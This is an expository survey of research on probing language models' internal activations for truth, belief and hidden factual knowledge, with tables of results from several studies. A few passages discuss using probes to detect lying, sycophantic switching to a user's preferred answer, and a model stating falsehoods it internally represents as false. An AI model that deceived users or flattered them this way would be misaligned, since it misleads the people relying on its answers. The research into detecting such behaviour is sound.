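| Model | Model's own answers (%) | Unsupervised probe (%) | Probe with labels (%) |
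|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Much of the four-point average gain comes from T5, and the other four models gain less than two points on average. GPT-J, the only one that writes from left to right as most current chat models do, reached just 61.7%. Most of the datasets also consisted of questions about a text in the prompt, such as whether a movie review was positive, so the results provide little evidence about facts stored in the weights.

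Another test also suggests that a probe can find information that the output doesn't reflect. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage wrong answers. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

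### Other features that fit the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, instead of truth. If the probe gives p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, the probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that if the loss treats the two answers symmetrically, any probe can be changed to classify the questions in any other way without changing its loss.

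These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. The researchers therefore added features to prompts to test whether the method would detect them. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and two versions of T5 with 11 billion weights each.

One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Many probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method instead identified the added word every time. Others didn't, and the only difference was the random numbers their training started from. Principal component analysis and clustering, two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data, also picked up the added word.

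A more realistic prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, this effect was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing the opinion itself.

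In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies, but it never stated her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method misclassified texts about companies as Alice would, while remaining accurate on other subjects. The two standard methods mostly stayed accurate.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods failed because another feature was more prominent and they had no labels to identify the right one.

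Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without planting anything. They trained unsupervised probes on LLaMA 30B with plain facts and their negations, and the probes were only 50% to 57% accurate despite a very low loss. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, although about half of each group were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". However, these figures come from a probe with a hidden layer. A linear probe could detect negation less easily, because subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average score before the final function σ.

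### Transfer to negated statements

Probes trained with labels can also fail on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested theirs on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy on scientific facts at three late layers of LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. The last column is for probes that were also trained on the original facts and 550 labeled negations about companies.

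| Layer | Original facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, after extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

Accuracy below 50% means that the probes tended to reverse the truth of negated statements. The extra training brought them only slightly above chance.

Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe transfers depends heavily on the layer. They trained linear probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the original sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, which means they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well.

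The early-layer probes may have detected whether the city and country match. "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair, so such a probe would score it as true. The middle-layer probes can't have relied on matching alone, because matching gives the wrong answer for negated sentences. This is some evidence that the middle-layer probes detected something closer to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used late layers, so the choice of layer doesn't explain why they failed. Their older model, more complex probes or more varied sentences could be responsible.

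### Transfer to other subjects and situations

A probe may also work for simple facts but fail on questions that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues included statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Judging such a statement requires locating each city and counting those in Germany. Truth became readable in later layers for these statements than for single facts, and probes trained on single facts transferred less well to them. Asking the model to assess a statement's correctness also changed the truth directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks, so a probe's accuracy depends partly on the prompt.

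*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes transfer across a wider range of statements, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. It mainly used Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and also worked well on the other four.

The probes' successful transfer makes it less clear what they detect. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's story but not in the real world, and the ethical items describe good or bad conduct, such as telling a jury the correct information. A probe that treats these alike may detect something broader than belief about the world, such as whether a statement is acceptable in its context.

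The same probes failed in two situations that involved lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model answered a science or math question by itself, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind, and in those cases the probes would be right not to detect a lie.

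In the other situation, the prompt read, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." True statements went against what the user expected, so the researchers counted them as lies. Under this labeling, a probe that ignored the prompt and tracked factual truth should have scored close to 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the prompt disrupted the signal, so that the probe tracked neither factual truth nor what the user expected.

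Post-training seems to have worsened the problem with agreeable answers. Probes trained on four kinds of statement, excluding ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the base model of the Llama-3.3-70B family and 0.62 in the chat model.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the situations together, it performed well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one subject may fail to find them. However, a probe that works in every situation could instead be combining several separate signals. If a model marked true geography statements with one number and true chemistry statements with another, a probe that added the two numbers would work for both subjects even though the model had no common representation of truth.

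The angle between two probes is also a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but fewer than 100 dimensions account for most of the variation in this data. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in dimensions that hardly affect their output. Ying and colleagues gave more weight to dimensions that varied more, using

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √( aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb )

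where a and b are the probes' weights and Σ records how the test activations vary together. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. It predicts which probes will agree on a dataset, though not whether either detects truth.

### Truth, familiarity or ease of recall

Well-known facts are a poor test of whether a probe detects truth, because the true statements are usually also the familiar ones. Poulis and colleagues' negated sentences partly separate truth from familiarity. "Paris is not in France," for example, contains familiar names but is false. Ying and colleagues also asked for false statements that sounded plausible, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting odd combinations of words.

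A stricter test would include obscure truths and familiar falsehoods, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A probe that detects familiarity would reject the obscure truths and accept the familiar falsehoods. Ease of recall would need a separate check, because a model might easily confirm a statement even if the exact wording was rare in its training data. The researcher could compare facts that the model recalls reliably with facts that it only recognizes in a list. If the probe's output were much lower for the second group, the probe might be measuring how easily the model can retrieve a fact.

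### Did the answer come from memory or from the prompt?

Probes can also help show where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether a model recalled an answer or took it from the prompt. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and built a dataset called AttriWiki for each model from Wikipedia passages.

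The researchers first checked whether the model could produce a name without seeing the passage, using three different prompts. If any prompt produced the name, they removed it from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. If none did, they left the name in and removed a different one, so that the model had to read it. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence that called for the name. They kept the hidden states at the first token the model generated and at the last token of the name.

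The table shows the results on new articles as macro-F1, which weights both classes equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The two linear probes on the left used the first generated token, and the other two used the last token of the name.

| Model | Linear, final layer | Linear, all layers | Linear, all layers, end of name | Small network, all layers, end of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
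| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67. The wording therefore partly predicts whether a model knows a fact, probably because passages about facts it knows differ from other passages. The probes did much better than these classifiers.

The linear probe that used all layers at the first token was 92% to over 99% accurate on two existing sets of questions, SQuAD and WebQuestions. But a probe could do well on these just by detecting whether the prompt contains a passage, because SQuAD always supplies a passage containing the answer and WebQuestions supplies none. To rule this out, Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

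The probe seems to detect more than whether the model knows the fact. When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. If it had only detected stored knowledge, it should have classified them as coming from memory.

In a harder test, the prompt included an unrelated passage containing the correct answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and the small network's fell to 0.541, close to chance. Both probes seem to rely partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt, the small network more so. The model may also sometimes have copied the answer from the unrelated passage, and in those cases classifying the answer as coming from the prompt was correct.

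Such a probe could help separate recall from reading in tests like WikiProfile, where the model sees part of a Wikipedia page. The probe doesn't show whether the answer is true, because a model can recall a falsehood. Brink and colleagues found that relying on an irrelevant passage when the answer had to come from memory raised the error rate by up to about 70%, but many answers drawn from the right source were also wrong.

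### Changing the activations

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, a researcher can change the activations along it, much as in the abstention experiment on Gemma 3 27B. She replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + a · w

where w is the truth direction and a sets the size and sign of the change. If the direction plays the role of truth, a negative a should make the model treat true statements as false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a test of this kind in 2023. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they asked a model whether a statement was true, replaced activations that seemed to encode truth with ones that seemed to encode falsehood, and measured the probabilities of "True" and "False".

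A change in those probabilities shows that the intervention affects the answer, but the direction might only make the word "True" more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein propose a broader test. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher alters its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false, the model should recommend something else, even though nobody has asked it whether the sentence is true. For comparison, the researcher should also make changes of the same size in random directions, since any large change could disrupt the model.

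Ying and colleagues found that changing a model's activations along a direction specific to one subject raised its confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while changing them along the general direction made performance slightly worse. They suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers.

The model may still use a general representation of truth despite the weak effect. The researchers found at least five directions, all at right angles to one another, that each separated true statements from false ones across all subjects. If the model uses several of them, changing one may leave enough information in the others. A stronger test would change them together and at several layers. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a probe by accuracy alone, because the direction that transfers best may not be the one that affects the output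 most.

### Four requirements for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief. They think studying these representations is more promising than inferring beliefs from behavior, because researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model. The table applies their requirements to the fact that Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*.

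| Requirement | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | The probe scores "Darwin wrote it" as true, along with most other well-documented facts |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | "Darwin wrote it" and "It was written by Darwin" score alike, and "Darwin did not write it" scores the opposite |
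| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | A direction found with statements about cities also works for authors |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Altering it changes what the model writes about Darwin |

Each requirement is a matter of degree. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein only ask for enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well, and because a researcher needs some clear cases of belief before she can identify false ones. They follow the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can interpret a speaker of an unknown language only by assuming that most of her beliefs are true. The requirement covers only subjects on which the model should be well informed. It would still work poorly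 for a model trained mostly on false text, whose beliefs could be reasonable given its training but largely wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be a better standard for such a model, but consider it much harder to test in general.

Uniformity is the easiest requirement to dispute. A model might track truth in one way for geography and in another for chemistry, and still use both when it answers. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of belief. They require uniformity partly because a researcher who wants to read a model's belief on an unsettled question has no labels for it and must use a probe trained on other questions. Better methods might also find a regular pattern across layers where current probes find only separate directions.

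Accuracy on held-out statements provides less evidence for use than for any other requirement. Use is hard to test because, as with bets, the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. Making the representation of a fact more accurate should lead to a better answer if the model is trying to inform the user, but it could lead to a more convincing falsehood if the model is trying to deceive them.

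## Why do the methods disagree about the same fact?

Researchers can measure how much the methods disagree by applying several of them to the same model and questions. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods use different thresholds for counting a fact as known. Some remains even when the methods only rank answers, and this is harder to explain.

### How often the verdicts differ

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Each method classified every question as known or unknown to the model. The questions were multiple choice, 1,000 from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues.

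The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect what a model knows. They added spaces or a typo, shuffled the options, or put an easy solved question in front, such as "What is 2+2?". The table shows how often each method classified a question the same way before and after the change, for Mistral-7B on MMLU. The last column shows the share of questions that a method classified as unknown both before and after shuffling, out of those it classified as unknown at least once.

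| How the method decides | Same verdict, extra spaces (%) | Same verdict, shuffled options (%) | Same verdict, solved example (%) | Overlap of "unknown", shuffled options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability with a cut-off | 89 | 75 | 99 | 28 |
| Stated confidence with a cut-off | 87 | 76 | 63 | 61 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 80 | 81 | 56 | 76 |
| Model judges whether its answer is true | 80 | 63 | 66 | 46 |
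| Model says whether it needs more information | 92 | 89 | 79 | 47 |
| Model may choose "none of the above" | 93 | 93 | 92 | 25 |

The "none of the above" test looks the most stable under shuffling because it classifies most questions as known every time. It classifies fewer than a tenth as unknown, and those are largely different questions each time. Token probability gave the same verdict 99% of the time after a solved example was added. But the model changed its answer on 32% of the questions classified as known both times, and at most one of the two answers can be right.

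These inconsistencies come partly from the models, though Zhao and colleagues blame only the methods. Mistral gave the same answer to only 53% to 73% of the questions that a method classified as known both before and after shuffling. A method can assign high confidence to one answer and low confidence to another without contradicting itself. In other cases the method is clearly at fault. The solved example for the "more information" test ended with the model saying "No", and the models seem to have copied this reply. The overlap of "unknown" verdicts for Mistral fell to 2%.

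A total score can hide these disagreements. Researchers usually grade such methods by a number that combines the share of "unknown" verdicts that are right with the share of the model's real gaps that the method finds. When the model judged its own answers, this number was 0.50 both before and after the small changes, although shuffling the options reversed 37% of the verdicts. The methods didn't become steadily more consistent with larger models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that confidence methods that did well on calibration or discrimination often changed their scores when the prompt was reworded, or failed to change them when the answer's meaning changed.

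### Where each method draws the line

Agreement between different methods fell as low as 7%, for Mistral on HellaSwag. Two methods can disagree this much even if they rank the questions in exactly the same order, because they can use different cutoffs for what counts as known. Suppose one method classifies the top 95% of the questions as known and another only the top 5%. They agree only on the top 5% and the bottom 5%, or 10% of the questions.

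On HellaSwag, the stated-confidence method and the classifier classified most questions as unknown, while the "none of the above" and "more information" tests classified nearly all of them as known. The cut-offs seem to have contributed to this disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that the automatic procedure for choosing them sometimes set them as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. High agreement can also be uninformative, because two methods that each classify 90% of the questions as known, independently of each other, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them.

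Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced an extreme disagreement to a cut-off. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, and half the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

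Most of this information had reached the output. Let the margin be the difference between the scores the model computes for its two possible answers before the softmax:

m = s(yes) − s(no)

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin m is above 0, and the margin was above 0 for every problem, so it answered "yes" to all of them. The margin still tended to be higher for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). Replacing 0 with a fitted cut-off of about 2.9 raised accuracy on new kinds of argument from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by lowering the margins until they were centered on 0. In the version with 8 billion weights, the AUROC was 0.980 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe.

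Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their experiment can't establish this for facts, because the premises were in the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. The probe also partly detected whether a conclusion sounded plausible, since a probe trained without the premises still reached 0.817. But the experiment shows that comparing a trained probe with a model's bare "yes" or "no" is unfair. The tester should compare the probe with the model's probabilities and fit a cut-off for both.

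### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Moving a cut-off leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't explain why two methods rank them differently. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge by the ranking alone. For each question, they pair every right answer a with every wrong answer b and compute

K = (1/N) · Σ [ S(a) > S(b) ]

where N is the number of pairs and S is the score a method gives to an answer. The bracket counts 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, including when the two tie. Different wordings of the right answer count as separate answers, so a model that favors "New York City" but not "NYC" gets only part of the credit. K is 1 if every right answer outranks every wrong one.

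The formula works for any score, so the researchers can compare methods on equal terms. They say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its internal states has a significantly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all trained to follow instructions, on 1,683 to 1,770 questions per model. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a work's author. Each had one clear answer that was hard to guess. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another model graded the answers.

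"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" compared a linear probe with three output-based scores: the token probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe's average K was higher than the best of the three in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent, for example, to a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

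P(True) was the best output-based score every time, and Llama's gap is small because its P(True) did well. So the methods disagree partly because judging an answer and producing one are different kinds of output. These models could often recognize a right answer that they were unlikely to produce.

### Answers that never appear

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the list, and on 9% of the questions the probe ranked it first although the model had never sampled it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter criteria: no wording of the right answer appeared in any sample, the token probability of the reference answer was below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly. The requirement about wordings probably accounts for most of the difference, because an answer with a probability of at least 1% would almost certainly appear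 in 1,000 samples.

Luck is unlikely to explain these results for questions about spouses. The researchers' grading data contain over 200 different answers per question for each model, so a random order would rarely put the right one first. Luck is a more likely explanation when a question has few candidate answers. With one right answer and four wrong ones, a random order puts the right one first a fifth of the time. Grading errors also matter, because one wrong label can make a perfect ranking look imperfect or an imperfect one look perfect. The grader was over 99% accurate overall, but about 9% of the answers it accepted for questions about manufacturers were wrong.

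### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores for all the candidate answers from Gemma-2-9B. The researchers accepted both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as right.

| Answer | Right? | Token probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
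| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction ranked correctly. Token probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "Volvo" just below "BMW Group", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1.

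A tester who asked the question directly would probably get "BMW" and conclude that Gemma doesn't know the fact. Counting answers would lead to the same conclusion, with BMW at about 76%. P(True) would rate "Volvo Buses" as correct, but it would also rate "BMW" as correct. Gekhman and colleagues conclude from the probe's ranking that the model has the fact in its weights but fails to express it.

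However, the probe's highest score is only 0.465, so a tester using the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six answers. The scores in some pairs are also very close, such as 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group".

### Is a correct ranking knowledge?

A model can get a perfect K even if it only weakly prefers the correct answer, because the formula doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. Suppose a detective gives the butler a 5% chance of being the murderer and each of 95 other suspects a 1% chance. If the butler did it, her ranking is perfect, but nobody would say she knew he was the murderer.

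The probe's 0.465 isn't a credence of 46.5% either. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a different mix would have shifted its outputs while leaving their order much the same. The experiment therefore measured only how the probe ranked the answers, so the low score doesn't show whether the model believes or doubts "Volvo Buses".

Rankings within one question are still useful because they rule out an alternative explanation for a probe's success. A probe that classifies answers to many questions can do well by detecting which questions are hard for the model, without any information about the right answer. When every candidate answers the same question, difficulty can't help to rank them. A consistently correct ranking is therefore decent evidence that the model stores something about the fact, which is the weakest claim people make when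 they say that a model knows it.

It is weaker evidence for any stronger claim. The researchers used one wording per question, although their definition averages K over all paraphrases, and they didn't test related facts. The probe was also far from reliable. At least one sample was right for about 44% of the questions, but the sample with the highest probe score was right for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, choosing by probe score would have given a right answer 32% of the time.

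### What training adds to the probe

The probe learned from 2,000 questions with labeled answers, whereas the three output-based scores were not trained. Some of the probe's advantage might therefore come from the labels rather than from the model.

The probe probably didn't learn the tested facts from its training data. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. A linear probe also has little capacity to memorize names, and one trained on half as many questions did almost as well.

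But the probe could have learned what right answers look like. Its examples of right answers matched the reference answers word for word, while its examples of wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces odder text. A probe trained on these might favor names in the form a database would use, which is also the form of the reference answers that the researchers added to the candidates. Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of a model's written answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Their models often failed by writing fragments, so this result may apply less to short names.

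A tester could settle the matter by adding the reference answer to a different question, such as somebody else's spouse, to each list as a decoy. If the probe ranked the decoys about as high as the right answers, it would be responding to the form of the answers.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against a different mistake by training their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the model's internal states would contain the information that the labels describe. A probe trained on right answers to questions the model knows and wrong answers to questions it doesn't may only learn to detect whether the model knows the subject. It would then be poor at choosing among answers to the same question.

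### Would a better prompt reveal the fact?

Strictly, a model has hidden knowledge only if the probe beats every possible score based on the model's outputs. The researchers could test only three such scores, each with one prompt per model. They did not optimize the prompt used to elicit answers, and they acknowledge that a carefully written one might do much better. The prompts also asked for the answer alone, without the thinking that helped models recall facts in WikiProfile.

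Many of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples might therefore appear under another prompt. That would refute the claim that the model can't express them, and extracting them wouldn't require a probe. It would still be consistent with the claim that the model stores them, and would support that claim if the new prompt contained no information about the answers.

The most informative experiment would be to try several prompts on the 7.2% of questions for which no right answer appeared, including some prompts with solved examples and some that let the model think before answering. If the right answers still didn't appear, there would be a much stronger case that the model has knowledge that can be reached only through internal access. Fitting a cut-off wouldn't help here, because it can't change the order of the answers. The tested models have 7 to 9 billion weights and date from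 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap in current models is also unknown.

### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

If a probe favors the truth and the model states a falsehood, the model is not necessarily lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examines how confident the model and the probe are when they disagree, and distinguishes three kinds of disagreement. We can illustrate them with the paper's question of whether the musician Sting is a police officer.

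- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. For example, the model gives "yes" 90% and the probe gives "no" 55%.
- In what they call deception, both are confident and only the probe is right. The model gives "yes" 90% and the probe gives "no" 95%. They use the word without implying that the model intends to mislead anyone.
- Heterogeneity is a pattern across many questions. The probe does better on some of them and the model's direct answers do better on others.

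The tests used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021 and are far weaker than today's models. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science questions with two options, and CREAK contains true and false claims. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the accuracy from averaging the model's and the probe's probabilities, and a dash means that averaging did not improve on the probe.

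| Questions | Model | Direct answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues found that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on questions where the answer was uncertain. Suppose the model and the probe give opposite answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 45 right, while the probe is 55% confident in every answer and gets 55 right. The probe is well calibrated and gets ten more right, but it hasn't found any fact that the model held with confidence but didn't output.

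On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many cases that fit the definition of deception, and the probe also made many errors there. But direct questions worked worst on CREAK, where the answers were barely better than guessing. A badly placed cut-off, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B say "yes" to everything, would produce the same pattern. The researchers used a single prompt and think a better one would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

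Training explains part of the gap here too. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on questions paired with correct answers, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. This comparison may favor the model, since training can adjust all of its weights while the probe has only a few. But it shows that a probe's lead over the direct answers of a model without this training doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge is missing from its output.

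### Combining methods

If two methods make different mistakes, combining them can be better than choosing one. Liu and colleagues used a weighted average:

p = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

The probe's weight, λ, was chosen on 500 separate questions for each dataset. Suppose λ is 0.6, and the probe gives the right answer a probability of 45% while the model gives it 90%. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.63, so the combination gets the question right even though the probe alone got it wrong. On SciQ, combining the two raised GPT-J's accuracy by 1.9 points over the probe alone. In the three other cases where combining them helped, the gain was less than a point.

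A more recent method, from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, adjusts a model's stated confidence and combines it with how consistently the model gives the answer when sampled. The paper describes how models overstate their confidence in almost any claim about a subject they know little about. To correct for this, the method has the model produce several alternative answers and rate each one separately, then divides each rating by the total. If a model states 90% for Darwin and 60% for Wallace, its adjusted confidence in Darwin is 0.9/1.5 = 60%.

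Such combinations better predict whether an answer is right, but they don't explain why the methods disagreed. Averaging can make the reason harder to find, because a combined score of 50% might come from two methods that both give about 50%, or from one that gives nearly 0% and another that gives nearly 100%.

### Scores that cannot all be credences

The methods disagree partly because some of their scores don't behave like probabilities. For the Volvo B58, Gemma's P(True) was 98% for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Someone with these credences would pay 98 cents for a ticket on each company that pays $1 if that answer is correct. At most one ticket can win, so she would lose at least 96 cents.

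In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared stated confidence, P(True) and answer frequency in Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, using 16 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. In another version of the paper, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, they call their set of tests CoherenceBench.

One test adds up a model's confidence in all the different answers it gives to a SimpleQA question. The total should be 1. It was off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True). Answer frequencies always add up to 1, so they can't fail this test.

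A second test compares a model's confidence on a two-step question with its confidence on an easier version that supplies the answer to the first step. For example, the two questions might be where the author of *On the Origin of Species* was born and where Charles Darwin was born. Matta and colleagues reason that a model should be at least as confident about the easier question. When they measured confidence by answer frequency, the model was less confident on 31% of the easier questions. With stated confidence and P(True), this happened on only 4.9%, because nearly all their values were close to 1. These two measures were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.60, against 0.83 for answer frequency.

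The paper's 31% figure overstates how incoherent the model is. Some of the violations could be noise. If the model's true frequencies were 80% for the harder question and 85% for the easier one, 16 samples of each would put them in the wrong order about 27% of the time. The researchers reply that violations persisted when they took more samples, but the result they cite concerns rewording rather than the two-step questions. They also describe the drops in confidence as substantial, which noise would explain less easily.

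A coherent model could also fail the test. Suppose it firmly but wrongly believes that Wallace wrote the book, and it knows where Wallace was born but not where Darwin was. It will answer the harder question confidently, and its confidence should drop when the easier question names Darwin. The model has a false belief, but its credences are consistent. To exclude such cases, a tester would count only questions on which the model gets the first step right.

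Matta and colleagues also point out that even a real violation could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that its answer frequencies don't equal its credences. Either way, a tester shouldn't treat the frequencies as the credences of a coherent believer. The totals for stated confidence and P(True) are stronger evidence, because a total of 5 or 6 can't be sampling noise.

A well-calibrated model can still be incoherent in this way. In the other version of the paper, Matta and colleagues trained a model by penalizing it whenever a bookmaker could exploit its confidence. They report that this made the model more coherent than training on the squared error of its reports did. Such training may make a model's scores more consistent with one another without making its answers more accurate.

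### When agreement is a shared error

The methods should agree about a fact that appears often and consistently in the training text. The model then gives almost all its probability to one answer, so it repeats that answer in nearly every sample, rates it highly and should bet on it. For example, the methods should agree on whether a current model knows who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and a disagreement would suggest a mistake in the test.

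But the methods can also agree on a falsehood that the training text often repeats, and a probe may not reveal the error. Ashuach and colleagues cite work which found that when a model errs because it has retrieved something false, its internal states look the same as when it is right. The methods agree in such a case because they all depend on what the model has learned. Their agreement is good evidence that the model believes the claim, in whatever sense models believe things, but it is not independent evidence that the claim is true.

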